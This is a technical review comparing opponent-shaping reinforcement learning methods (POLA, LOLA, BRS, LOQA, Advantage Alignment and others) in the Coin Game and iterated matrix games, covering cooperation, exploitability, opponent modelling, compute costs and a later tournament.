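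Taking the other agent's coin therefore lowers the pair's total score by 1, while taking one's own coin raises it by 1. If both agents chase every coin, each collects half. Per coin, an agent then gains 1/2 on average from collecting and loses 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 when the other agent takes its coins, so its expected score is 0. If each collects only its own colour, each can score at most 1/3 per step, which corresponds to the pair collecting a coin every one and a half steps.

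Cooperation is harder to learn in the coin game than in the matrix game. An agent must first learn to move towards coins, then to leave some of them alone, and then to make that restraint depend on what the other agent does with its coins. It can see the other agent's choice only over several moves.

Zhao and colleagues measured the agents' scores and the proportion of collected coins that matched the collector's colour. POLA-DiCE agents collected a larger proportion of their own coins than LOLA-DiCE agents and came close to the maximum cooperative score. They also scored close to 0, the best possible result, against a fixed opponent that always takes the shortest path to the coin. LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to take every coin, and their later training was highly unstable. Again, none of the eight inner step sizes tested changed this.

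That is a striking result for LOLA, because the Coin Game was one of its original successes. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds*, a post about the original method, reports that LOLA agents collected more coins and scored far more points than agents trained with other approaches. The two sets of results are not comparable, for several reasons:

- The original program had a bug. When both agents reached a coin at the same time, it always gave the coin to the red agent. Zhao and colleagues fixed this, so that both agents collect the coin, and consider the original results irreproducible because of such bugs.
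- They used LOLA-DiCE instead of the original policy-gradient version of LOLA.
- Their sampled games were shorter, to save time and memory.
- Their network had more hidden units and a GRU in place of a simpler recurrent network. It can express more policies, but it may also be harder to train.

Because so many things changed at once, LOLA's failure cannot be traced to a single cause, and it does not rule out LOLA learning to cooperate in a corrected Coin Game. However, POLA-DiCE succeeded where a tuned LOLA-DiCE failed, with the same environment, network and batch size.

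Zhao and colleagues' code also had bugs. After fixing them, Silent-Zebra reran both experiments and reported slightly better results for POLA-DiCE in the dilemma, comparable ones in the Coin Game, and no change for LOLA-DiCE. Since July 2023, the Coin Game commands have specified four inner steps of size 0.01 with batches of 1,000, instead of two steps of 0.02 with batches of 2,000. The simulated opponent can still move about as far in total, but the smaller steps are less likely to overshoot the proximal solution. With limited memory, doubling the number of inner steps requires halving the batch.

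### What the training costs

One seed of the full-history dilemma took 8 to 10 hours on a single GPU, and one seed of the Coin Game took about 24 hours. The GPUs were NVIDIA Tesla T4s and P100s, which were modest even in 2022. Running 10 seeds of one method in the dilemma therefore took 80 to 100 GPU-hours, whereas most experiments with one-step memory took minutes on ordinary processors. Zhao and colleagues add that their total computation, including exploratory runs, was significantly higher than the published plots required.

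Sampling takes most of the computation. Each outer step needs K + 1 batches of games, so with K = 2 and M = 200, a single update of one agent uses 600 batches, or 1.2 million games. A whole run in the dilemma uses about 120 million games per agent, compared with 80 million for LOLA-DiCE.

The published plots count outer steps on the horizontal axis, about 20,000 for both methods. Counting sampled games instead would stretch POLA's curves by a factor of 1.5, though Zhao and colleagues note that this would not change their conclusions. Counting adopted policies would shorten the curves, since a POLA agent changes its actual policy only about 100 times. POLA needs a lot of simulated play but few changes to the agent's actual policy, so it suits settings with a fast and accurate simulator. Zhao and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the game's dynamics, but they say a learned model of the environment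 could in principle take the place of that knowledge.

POLA-DiCE-PPO is a variant of POLA-DiCE intended to reduce the number of games sampled. It borrows an idea from PPO, replacing the log-probabilities in the DiCE factor with ratios between the current probability of an action and its probability when the game was sampled, so that several gradient steps can use the same games. On the first step of each loop, the gradients are identical to those of POLA-DiCE.

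Reusing games in the inner loop alone saves little when K = 2, because each outer step still needs two batches instead of three. Reusing them in the outer loop, which has 200 steps, would save much more, but it made agents learn reciprocity significantly less consistently. A likely reason is that the second-order gradients from the first batch become inaccurate as agent 1's policy moves away from the policy that generated that batch. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing new games every few outer steps as a compromise, but left that to future work.

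### Does a fixed defector test reciprocity?

An agent that cooperates with its training partner and defects against a permanent defector is not an unconditional cooperator. It may still not give a selfish learner a reason to cooperate, because the learner can find policies between always cooperating and always defecting.

Consider an agent that defects only if the other player defected in each of the last two rounds. (Players who remember one round cannot follow this rule, but a recurrent network can.) At f = 1.33 it would pass both tests:

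- Two such agents always cooperate and earn 0.33 per round.
- Against a permanent defector, the agent cooperates twice and then stops. It loses 0.67 in total, or about 0.013 per round over 50 rounds, which is hard to distinguish from the best score of 0.

If the other player defects every second round, the agent never sees two defections in a row, so it always cooperates. The other player earns 0.665 and 0.33 in alternate rounds, an average of about 0.50, while the agent earns almost exactly 0. That average is about 50% more than the other player would earn from steady cooperation, so a selfish learner would have an incentive to learn to alternate.

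There is no evidence that POLA-DiCE agents follow this rule. But the outer POLA agents with neural policies in the one-step game forgave an isolated defection 45% of the time at the same f, just below the level at which such a defection becomes profitable. Zhao and colleagues report no comparable figure for the full-history game. A similar gap exists in the Coin Game, where an opponent might steal only the coins next to it.

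Training provides some evidence that POLA agents are hard to exploit. Each agent's partner was also learning to raise its own return, so it had many opportunities to find an exploit, yet cooperation between them came close to the maximum. However, the partner took account of how the agent would respond to its policy, and a heavy penalty kept each of its updates small, so it may have missed an exploit that a naive learner would find.

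A direct test would freeze a trained agent, train a new naive learner against it from a random start, and record how often the learner ends up cooperating and what each player earns. Another test would let a POLA agent keep learning while it plays a naive learner. The original LOLA paper includes a comparison of the second kind in the one-step game, but Zhao and colleagues report neither test for their recurrent agents. Later researchers used stronger opponents than the fixed defector in the Coin Game.

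## Updates when the opponent's policy must be inferred

In the experiments so far, each agent could read the other's parameters. That works when one program trains both agents, but an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent sees only the opponent's actions. With opponent modelling (OM), the agent fits a model of the opponent's policy to those actions and uses the model in place of the true parameters.

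### What observed actions leave open

Foerster and colleagues built an early version of this into LOLA. Agent 1 looks for the parameters that make the opponent's observed actions most probable:

θ̂₂ = arg max over θ of Σ ln π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the opponent's action in round t and sₜ is the state it was in. Agent 1 then uses θ̂₂ instead of θ₂ in the LOLA update, and keeps refitting the model to recent games because the opponent keeps changing.

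The fit to the observed games depends on θ only through the policy, so parameters that give the same policy fit equally well, however many games agent 1 watches. But LOLA's simulated step changes the opponent's logits by −ηM₂∇₂L₂, and M₂ comes from agent 1's model of the opponent. M₂ depends on whether agent 1 chooses a table or a network for that model and, with a network, also on the initial weights and the path that the fitting takes.

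In the Coin Game, Foerster and colleagues found that agents using a fitted model of the opponent picked up coins of their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for agents with access to the true parameters and 50% for indiscriminate collection. They attributed the gap to noise and bias in the gradients, since an agent cannot recover the exact weights of a network. They gave the example of reordering the hidden units, which does not affect the update. Rescaling a unit's weights does affect it, and an agent cannot detect either change from the opponent's actions. More data would reduce the errors in the estimated policy but would not determine which weights to assume, so Zhao and colleagues call LOLA ill-specified in this setting.

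An example with a pre-conditioned model shows how much the parameterization of the opponent model can matter. Suppose both players toss a coin in every state, and agent 1 has inferred this correctly. It can store the opponent's five logits in a plain table, or it can use a matrix from Zhao and colleagues, in which the logit in DD is the stored number for DD and every other logit is its own stored number minus twice the one for DD. Both models represent this opponent exactly. The table below gives one LOLA update for each model at f = 4/3 and γ = 0.96, with the values of η that Silent-Zebra used for them. Each row lists the states from the viewpoint of the player it describes.

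| | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent's predicted cooperation, plain table (η = 3) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Opponent's predicted cooperation, pre-conditioned (η = 1) | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Pull on agent 1's logits, plain table | −1.68 | +0.68 | −1.68 | +0.68 | −0.08 |
| Pull on agent 1's logits, pre-conditioned | −0.60 | −0.78 | −1.39 | −0.78 | −0.18 |

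In the pre-conditioned model, raising the stored number for DD (mutual defection) raises the DD logit and lowers each of the other four logits by twice as much. The simulated opponent gains more from defecting in those four states than it loses by cooperating in DD, so it learns to cooperate in DD and almost nowhere else. Agent 1 should defect against such an opponent, and its update moves it toward defection in every state.

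Changing η does not fix this, because the shaping pull towards cooperation in DC and CC is largest at an η of about 0.2, where it is only about half the size of the opposing pull from agent 1's own return.

### Fitting a model between updates

Zhao and colleagues call their version for sampled play POLA-OM. One round of training goes like this:

1. The two agents play 200 batches of 2,000 games with their current policies.
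2. Agent 1 treats each of the opponent's moves as the right answer to a classification problem, with the state as the input, and adjusts its model to predict the moves. It starts from the previous round's model, so it has to learn only what has changed.
3. Agent 1 runs a POLA-DiCE update in a simulator, with the fitted model as the simulated opponent's starting policy.
4. Agent 1 adopts its new policy and keeps the fitted model for the next round.

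The model has the same architecture as the agent's own network. Agent 1 also trains a critic for the opponent, using the opponent's rewards.

The 200 batches for each update contain 400,000 games, or 20 million moves by the opponent. Agent 1 observes about 40 million games in a run of about 100 updates in the full-history dilemma, and about 100 million in a run of about 250 updates in the Coin Game. These games are all played against the actual opponent, whereas POLA-DiCE with access to parameters needs no such games because it can do all its sampling in the simulator. POLA's large outer penalty probably helps the fitting, since a policy that changes only a little per update is easier to track.

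With opponent modelling, agent 1 does not need to see the opponent's parameters, but it still has to know the rules of the game and the opponent's payoffs, and to assume a learning rule for the opponent.

An opponent's payoffs cannot be inferred from its actions alone. Suppose a second player also cooperates with probability 0.5 in every state, but privately values each of its own cooperative moves at an extra 0.5. At f = 4/3, cooperating costs 1/3, so this player gains 1/6 from each cooperative move. Its gradient is +0.25 on each of the logits for DD, DC, CD and CC, compared with −0.5 for an ordinary player. The two players currently behave identically, but this one will learn to cooperate more and the ordinary player will learn to cooperate less.

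*Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) also points out that an agent that doesn't know the opponent's utility cannot tell which way the opponent will move, even if it knows the opponent's learning algorithm. Its method predicts the opponent's learning step from data instead of assuming a gradient step. The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and its slopes from observed examples.

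Estimating the opponent's step would also remove M₂, at least in principle. Suppose the model has parameters φ and logits x₂ = Qφ. The step that agent 1 observes in φ is Q⁻¹ times the step in the logits, and the gradient of agent 1's loss with respect to φ is Qᵀ times its gradient with respect to the logits. Q cancels when the two are multiplied in the shaping term. It does not cancel in LOLA, which computes the opponent's step from a gradient and so has Qᵀ where the observed step has Q⁻¹. The estimate requires data on how the opponent's learning responds to different policies of agent 1.

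### A test that changes only the opponent model

Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the opponent model's parameterization in the prisoner's dilemma with one-step memory at f = 1.33. Both agents had plain tables as policies and modeled each other with plain tables, neural networks or the pre-conditioned tables from the example above. Each agent fitted its model to the other's exact probabilities, as if it had watched infinitely many games, so sampling noise could not affect the results.

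This version of POLA has the same two loops as POLA-DiCE, but it uses exact losses and weights all five states equally in the penalties. Agent 1 takes one outer step per update, after 100 or 200 inner steps. The outer penalty has no effect on a single step, so agent 1's update is an ordinary gradient step on a tabular policy, as in LOLA. This version therefore differs from LOLA only in how it simulates the opponent.

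The table gives the average probabilities of cooperating, with the inner settings from Silent-Zebra's commands. The commands specify 10 runs of 50 updates for each row, and β_in = 3 for all three POLA rows.

| Method and opponent model | Inner step size | Inner steps | DD | DC | CD | CC | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA, table | 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
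| LOLA, network | 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LOLA, pre-conditioned | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| POLA, table | 0.2 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| POLA, network | 0.05 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| POLA, pre-conditioned | 0.15 | 200 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

LOLA with the pre-conditioned model ended close to where naive learners end in this game (0.07 in DC and CD, 0.19 in CC). POLA reached reciprocity with all three models, and its results with a table and a network agree to two decimal places in every state.

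LOLA needed an η 15 times as large for the tabular policy as for the network policy. POLA used the same β_in throughout. If its inner loop converges, the inner step size affects only that loop's speed and stability. In the main experiment, however, outer POLA needed a new η for each kind of policy.

POLA's pre-conditioned row differs from its other two, mostly in DD and the start state. An estimate like the one for POLA-DiCE, with a linear loss and a quadratic penalty around the uniformly random policy, suggests why. With the plain table, 100 steps cover 95% of the distance to the proximal solution. With the pre-conditioned table, 200 steps cover about 99% or more of it in four of the five independent directions, but only 22% in the fifth, which consists mainly of the DD logit.

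### Which half of POLA matters more

LOLA's success with a network as its opponent model is the more surprising result. When both players' policies were networks, LOLA agents at f = 1.33 cooperated in CC with an average probability of only 0.41. In this test, the simulated opponent was still a network but each agent's own policy was a table, and the average was 1.00.

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because the opponent's simulated step, which usually points towards defection in every state, is less sensitive to parameterization than the agent's own step. The example with the pre-conditioned model fits this explanation, because its transformation was strong enough to turn the opponent's step towards cooperation in DD.

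If that is right, much of POLA's gain with ordinary networks comes from the outer update. Using an ordinary network as the opponent model did no harm in this test, and LOLA failed only with a matrix designed to couple the states strongly. Outer POLA, which keeps LOLA's gradient step for the opponent, also recovered most of the lost cooperation in the main experiment. Inner invariance protects against a badly chosen opponent model, but an agent that picks its own model can avoid choosing a bad one.

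This test used one game with five states, one value of f and a perfectly fitted model. At lower f, shaping outweighs self-interest by a smaller margin, so a milder distortion might matter. The runs with networks for both players also used different step sizes and more updates, so 0.41 and 1.00 are not strictly comparable.

### Opponent modelling with recurrent networks

In the full-history dilemma, POLA-OM agents behaved much like POLA-DiCE agents with access to the opponent's parameters. They nearly always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a fixed defector. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for both methods, including only two inner steps. With so few steps, the simulated opponent's update depends on parameterization almost as much as a plain gradient step does, so the result is further evidence that modeling the opponent with a neural network does little harm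 in this dilemma.

POLA-OM agents also learned reciprocity in the Coin Game, but they cooperated slightly less than agents with access to their opponent's parameters. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the fitted opponent model. They also changed the inner loop from two steps of size 0.02 with β_in = 5 to four steps of size 0.01 with β_in = 10, and report that the greater invariance helped.

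The single-choice formula for POLA-DiCE can be used to estimate how much this increased invariance. Suppose two models represent the same policy, but one amplifies a push on the logit ten times as much as the other. A plain gradient step moves the first model ten times as far as the second, while a converged inner loop moves both equally far. The estimate is only rough because the Coin Game has four moves, not two.

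| Coin Game settings | Inner steps | Step size | β_in | Ratio of distances moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POLA-DiCE, 2022 | 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 8.9 |
| POLA-OM, 2022 | 4 | 0.01 | 10 | 7.1 |
| POLA-OM, since July 2023 | 6 | 0.01 | 15 | 4.6 |

Zhao and colleagues (2022) attributed the lack of benefit from more than four steps to the smaller batches that limited memory forces. The last row of the table complicates this explanation. After fixing bugs in the code, Silent-Zebra reported better Coin Game results for POLA-OM than in the paper, using six inner steps and batches of 1,000 games instead of 2,000. The bugs may have hidden some of the benefit of extra steps. But the fixes, the number of steps, the penalty and the batch size all changed together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

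Zhao and colleagues ran LOLA-DiCE in both games only with the opponent's true parameters, and it failed even then. POLA-OM therefore did better with less information, which is a strong result for POLA as a whole. But these experiments also lack a comparison that would show whether invariance to the opponent model made the fitted model usable. That would require running POLA-OM with its outer loop intact and a single plain gradient step for the opponent.

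## Later comparisons in the Coin Game

Three papers from 2024 trained POLA agents with neural policies in the Coin Game, where each player has a colour and loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of that colour. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) tested whether a strong opponent could exploit trained POLA agents. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) compared POLA with its own method on scores, training times and larger grids. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) entered POLA in a league against LOQA and its own method.

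The three papers each propose a rival to POLA and share four authors from the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila. The comparisons are therefore not independent, and the authors had more reason to tune their own methods than to tune POLA.

### An opponent that searches for the best response

In Zhao and colleagues' main Coin Game runs, agent 1's gradient reflects only what the simulated opponent could learn in two short steps. If an opponent needs hundreds of steps to learn an exploit, agent 1 has almost no incentive to guard against it. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that this leaves POLA agents vulnerable to an opponent that keeps optimising against them.

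Their own method, Best Response Shaping (BRS), trains the agent against a "detective", a network that approximates the best response to the agent's current policy. This corresponds to the limit of ideal POLA as β_in approaches 0. The detective works as follows:

1. For each move it could make, the detective simulates short continuations of the game, in which it makes that move and then plays randomly against the agent. In the Coin Game it uses 16 samples of four steps.
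2. The average returns show how the agent reacts to each move. The detective's network combines them with the history of the game and chooses a move.
3. The detective learns to maximise its own return against recent versions of the agent, with a little noise added to their weights.
4. The agent's update differentiates through its own moves and also through the detective's move probabilities, which depend on the agent's policy through the simulated returns.

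The agent also trains against itself, with both players sharing one set of parameters. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game this is equivalent to training with shared rewards.

The comparison used three BRS agents and six POLA agents trained on a 3 × 3 grid, the latter with the public POLA code. Each pair played 32 games of 50 steps. The agents also played against a Monte Carlo tree search opponent, which samples many continuations against the agent's actual policy before each move and stands in for an opponent that has optimised for a long time. The table gives average rewards per step.

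| Agent | Against itself | Against an opponent that always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRS | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always cooperates | 0.34 | −0.31 |

The tree-search opponent cooperated fully with the BRS agents. Against the POLA agents, it earned more by defecting than it would have by always cooperating. This shows that the POLA agents are exploitable. The BRS agents may be exploitable too, because the search could have missed a profitable way to defect against them.

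POLA did better than BRS against the fixed defector. This fits the earlier point that an agent can stop a permanent defector and still be open to an opponent that defects now and then. Aghajohari and colleagues counted how often the agents cooperated in games between BRS and POLA, where defecting means taking the other player's coin:

| Probability of cooperating | POLA | BRS |
| --- | --- | --- |
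| At the start | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| After the opponent cooperated | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| After the opponent defected | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| After the opponent defected and the agent cooperated | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The last row measures forgiveness. POLA agents retaliated only 22 of the 72 times a BRS agent defected on their cooperation, while BRS agents retaliated 798 of the 950 times a POLA agent did the same to them. POLA agents therefore started defecting much more often than BRS agents and punished defection less reliably.

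By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, stealing a coin gains points on average if the victim retaliates less than a third of the time. Suppose both players are cooperating and one takes the other's coin. The thief gains 1 point. The next coin has the thief's own colour, and if the victim takes it in retaliation, the thief loses 2 points and misses the 1 point it would have collected. The POLA agents' retaliation rate of 0.31 is just below a third, although 72 cases are too few to distinguish the two. The BRS agents' rate of 0.84 is far above a third.

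The POLA agents also differed greatly from one another. Four cooperated with themselves, but other POLA agents and the tree-search opponent exploited them. The other two exploited unconditional cooperators and other POLA agents, but could not cooperate with themselves. The average of 0.23 that the agents earned against themselves therefore does not describe a typical agent. If the four cooperative agents had each earned 0.34, the other two would have averaged about 0.01.

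Zhao and colleagues reported that their POLA agents came close to the maximum cooperative score, but a third of the POLA agents in *Best Response Shaping* did not learn to cooperate with themselves. That paper gives no settings for its POLA runs, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### Shaping without the opponent's parameters

LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) replaces the simulated learning step with the assumption that the opponent chooses action b in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)). Here Q₂(s, b) is the opponent's action value, the return it expects if it takes action b in state s.

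Agent 1 influences the opponent's action value, Q₂, because the opponent's return depends on how agent 1 plays afterwards. If agent 1 becomes more likely to retaliate, Q₂ for defecting falls, and the assumed opponent defects less. Agent 1 can therefore use the log-probabilities of its own later moves to differentiate the opponent's assumed probabilities with respect to its own parameters. It never differentiates with respect to the opponent's parameters.

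Advantage Alignment simplifies this further. An advantage is how much better a move turns out for a player than that player's average result from the same state. The method uses an ordinary policy gradient, but replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] A₂(t),

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds k < t, and β sets the strength of the shaping (it is unrelated to POLA's penalty weights). If the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, the sum is positive, and agent 1 becomes more likely to make moves that benefit the opponent. If the opponent has been taking agent 1's coins, the sum is negative, and agent 1 becomes more likely to make moves that hurt the opponent. The formula thus rewards reciprocity directly.

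The three methods all remove the opponent's matrix M₂ from the shaping term. BRS uses a detective that responds to the agent's behaviour, LOQA models the opponent through its action values, and Advantage Alignment uses the opponent's advantages. All three keep agent 1's own matrix M₁ because they update agent 1 with gradient steps on its network weights. LOQA and Advantage Alignment still need the opponent's rewards to estimate its action values.

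Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term is also a sum of products of the two players' advantages. Their proof restricts the opponent's parameterization by assuming that the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, one for each state-action pair, are orthonormal (of unit length and perpendicular to each other). No real policy satisfies this condition exactly, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which makes the gradients for that state linearly dependent. The condition idealises a table in which states share no parameters, so the equivalence does not extend to a LOLA agent whose opponent is an ordinary network.

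### Scores and training times on the small grid

Aghajohari and colleagues trained 10 seeds each of LOQA, POLA and Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) on the 3 × 3 grid. M-FOS learns from experience how changes in its own policy affect other learners, so it needs no derivatives through the opponent's learning. The LOQA agents earned 0.30 per step against themselves, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, they earned −0.05, slightly less than the POLA agents' −0.03.

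The clearer difference was in training time. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, LOQA trained in two hours and POLA in eight. However, the appendix of *LOQA* gives 15 minutes for LOQA's Coin Game runs. The main text and the appendix also give different discount factors (0.7 and 0.96) and batch sizes (8,192 and 512 games). LOQA was clearly faster, but these discrepancies make the size of its advantage uncertain.

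LOQA also samples fewer games than POLA-DiCE in the Coin Game. With the settings from 2022, a POLA-DiCE agent samples about 300 million games in a run. LOQA's appendix specifies 6,000 iterations, which use about 3 million games at the smaller batch size and 49 million at the larger one.

Duque and colleagues' league again used 10 seeds per method, and each pairing played 50 episodes of 16 steps. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with themselves and with an unconditional cooperator, and the permanent defector did not exploit them. Duque and colleagues describe the agents' overall performance as similar to LOQA's. Each run took 30 minutes on an A100.

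This league differs from the earlier tests in ways that could matter for POLA. Its 16-step episodes give more weight to the opening moves, and the POLA agents in *Best Response Shaping* cooperated at the start only 56% of the time. Duque and colleagues also describe a penalty of 3 for a stolen coin instead of the usual 2, which makes theft more harmful and retaliation a stronger deterrent.

BRS used the most compute of the three competing methods, training for 48 hours on half an A100. Avoiding derivatives through the opponent's learning steps therefore does not guarantee a reduction in the compute needed for training.

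### Larger grids

On a larger grid, players need more moves to reach each coin, so random exploration rarely produces the sequence of moves needed to retaliate. Aghajohari and colleagues tested how grid size affects LOQA, POLA and M-FOS by training three seeds of each on grids up to 7 × 7.

Rewards per step fall as the grid grows, so each return was normalised by multiplying it by the largest possible distance between a player and a coin. Because the grid's edges wrap around, this distance is 2 on a 3 × 3 grid and 6 on a 7 × 7 grid. A run counted as "strong" if its agents earned a normalised return of at least 0.2 against each other and at least −0.2 against a permanent defector.

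All three LOQA runs met the threshold on every grid up to 6 × 6, and two of the three met it on 7 × 7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster. POLA had up to 10 hours per run, and LOQA had at most 2.

The strong threshold is less demanding than its name suggests. It requires only 0.033 per step between learners. On a 7 × 7 grid, two players who cooperate perfectly collect a coin about every 3.5 steps, so each earns about 0.14 per step, more than four times the threshold. POLA's failures are therefore substantial, and a slightly different threshold would probably not have changed the result much.

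The setup favoured LOQA in two respects. Aghajohari and colleagues used POLA's published settings for the 3 × 3 grid at every size, but raised LOQA's batch size to 2,048 games to reduce noise. They also set the strong threshold knowing that LOQA earned much higher returns than the other methods on large grids. In the prisoner's dilemma, POLA-DiCE was sensitive to its inner step size and inner penalty, so settings tuned for a 3 × 3 grid could easily be poor for a 7 × 7 grid. The experiment shows that POLA does not scale without retuning, but leaves open whether it could scale with retuning.

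Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in the Coin Game only on the 3 × 3 grid. They tested how it scales in other games, including Commons Harvest, where seven agents with limited views share apple bushes that stop regrowing if overharvested. The best of 10 Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.94 for the best baseline, but the baselines did not include POLA.

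### What could explain POLA's shortfall

POLA's weaknesses in these tests have at least three possible causes: its short look-ahead, the amount of sampling it needs at two levels, and its remaining dependence on how the policy is parameterized when the inner loop stops early.

**Short look-ahead.** If this is the cause, POLA agents should be vulnerable to opponents that optimise for longer, and the tree-search results agree. The comparison with BRS cannot isolate the look-ahead, because BRS also adds self-play, a buffer of past agents and a different network. However, Aghajohari and colleagues removed some of these parts one at a time, which narrows the possibilities:

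- Without the buffer and the added noise, BRS performed about as well, but varied more between runs. The diversity of training opponents is therefore probably not what protects BRS agents from the search.
- Without self-play, BRS agents exploited the tree-search opponent and did not cooperate with themselves. They resembled extortion strategies, which get a rational opponent to cooperate while keeping most of the benefit.

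A strong simulated opponent seems to protect against exploitation, but it does not produce mutual cooperation on its own. This matches the earlier experiment in which LOLA-DiCE learned to extort naive learners when it looked many steps ahead. POLA's short look-ahead therefore cannot explain why it scores lower against itself than BRS does (0.23 compared with 0.33). BRS's higher score depended on self-play, which POLA does not use.

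A direct test would be to train POLA with different numbers of inner steps and measure how much the tree search gains against each version. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of inner steps and looked at cooperation between learners, but not at exploitation by a stronger opponent.

If the two-level sampling explanation is right, POLA should be slow everywhere and learn less reliably where informative events are rare. POLA's longer training time on the same hardware supports the first prediction, and the results on larger grids are consistent with the second. A 50-step game between perfect cooperators contains about 33 coins on a 3 × 3 grid but only 14 on a 7 × 7 grid, so each sampled game on the larger grid gives less information about how the players react to theft.

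M-FOS also failed on every grid above 3 × 3, although it does not differentiate through simulated learning steps. Noise in POLA's nested derivatives therefore cannot be the only reason methods fail on larger grids. M-FOS has the added difficulty of learning a second policy over policies, so the two methods could have failed for different reasons. Retuning POLA's batch size and step sizes at each grid size would show whether its failures come from poor tuning or from a limit of the method.

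With two inner steps, the simulated opponent's response still depends on how its policy is parameterized almost as much as a plain gradient step does. If this mattered in the Coin Game, POLA agents with the same initial policy but different weights would learn different behaviour. The large variation among the six POLA seeds is consistent with this, but different seeds also start with different policies and sample different games. None of the three papers changed the parameterization while holding the policy fixed, so their results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

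BRS, LOQA and Advantage Alignment all learned reciprocity on the 3 × 3 grid while updating agent 1 by gradient steps on network weights, with M₁ uncorrected. Duque and colleagues also tried a version of Advantage Alignment that limits each policy change with PPO's clipping, but the plain version worked better in the Coin Game. Measuring updates in policy space is therefore not necessary for reciprocity in this game. It may still be necessary for LOLA's shaping term, which depends on second derivatives through the opponent's parameters.

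There is better evidence for the tree-search result and the difference in training time than for any explanation of them. Even the advantage of LOQA and Advantage Alignment lacks independent confirmation, because Lee and colleagues excluded both methods from their tournament after both failed a reproduction check.

### Substitutes for POLA in language-model agents

In 2025, research on opponent shaping with language models used methods that avoid POLA's nested derivatives. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) state that existing shaping algorithms cannot be applied directly to language models because the algorithms need higher-order derivatives, scale poorly or rely on components that transformers lack.

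ShapeLLM adapts M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER. The shaping model plays five episodes of 20 rounds against an opponent that updates after every episode. The shaping model's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes, and its weights are updated only after all five episodes, to maximise its total reward. It can therefore learn how its play affects the opponent's learning without simulating or differentiating that learning. Both players were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended in mutual defection, while a shaper steered a naive learner into an outcome that the shaper could exploit.

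*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses Advantage Alignment, citing its performance in complex games and its computational scalability. In every social dilemma tested, naive reinforcement learning drove the language models towards greedy behaviour. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a similar reason for interest in the method: its modified advantage fits directly into PPO and extends to more than two agents.

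Garcia Segura and colleagues note that PPO for language models usually includes a KL penalty, which is also part of POLA. The PPO penalty keeps the language model close to its original pre-trained version and applies only to the model's own policy, so it does not shape the opponent. POLA's outer penalty instead limits how far each update moves the agent from its latest policy.

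## POLA against other learning rules in a 2026 tournament

The Coin Game comparisons came from three papers that share authors. A separate team, Lee and colleagues, has since entered a tabular version of POLA in round-robin tournaments of four repeated matrix games: the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Their preprint promotes their own method, a trained update network called DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), and uses POLA as one of the baselines.

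### Checking outer POLA against the original code

Lee and colleagues checked most of the baselines against the original papers before the tournament. Their implementation of outer POLA matched the public code to within 10⁻⁹, and they report reproducing Zhao and colleagues' comparison of how often LOLA and outer POLA find TFT.

A programming error in the update is therefore unlikely to explain POLA's tournament results. The check is weaker evidence for the published comparison, because repeating the same calculation with the same settings should give the same answer. That comparison covers plain tables, networks and pre-conditioned tables at several values of f, and Lee and colleagues do not state which they reran. Their tournament entrant uses only plain tables. They also did not set a pass mark for this check in advance, although they did for M-FOS, LOQA and Advantage Alignment.

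### How POLA-OM* works

The entrant, POLA-OM*, combines outer POLA with a fitted model of the opponent. Two players meet for a "lifetime" of 50 matches of 20 rounds each, and they keep their policies from one match to the next. After each match, POLA-OM* does the following:

1. It fits a table of five logits to the opponent's observed moves. It takes 50 gradient steps after the first match and one step after each later match.
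2. It simulates one naive gradient step by this modelled opponent, using the opponent's payoffs and exact returns.
3. It solves its own proximal problem with up to 5,000 passes and adopts the resulting policy.

LOLA-OM, the LOLA entrant, uses the same kind of opponent model but updates its own policy with a single gradient step. The naive learner and M-FOS receive the opponent's actual policy after every match, so they need no model. DUOS observes only its own payoffs and the moves played.

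Lee and colleagues took POLA's settings from the published runs with plain tables, which used an inner step of 5, an own step of 0.3 and a penalty weight of 0.1. For each game, they divided both steps by c, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and multiplied the penalty weight by c. The value of c is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2 in matching pennies and 4 in the other two games.

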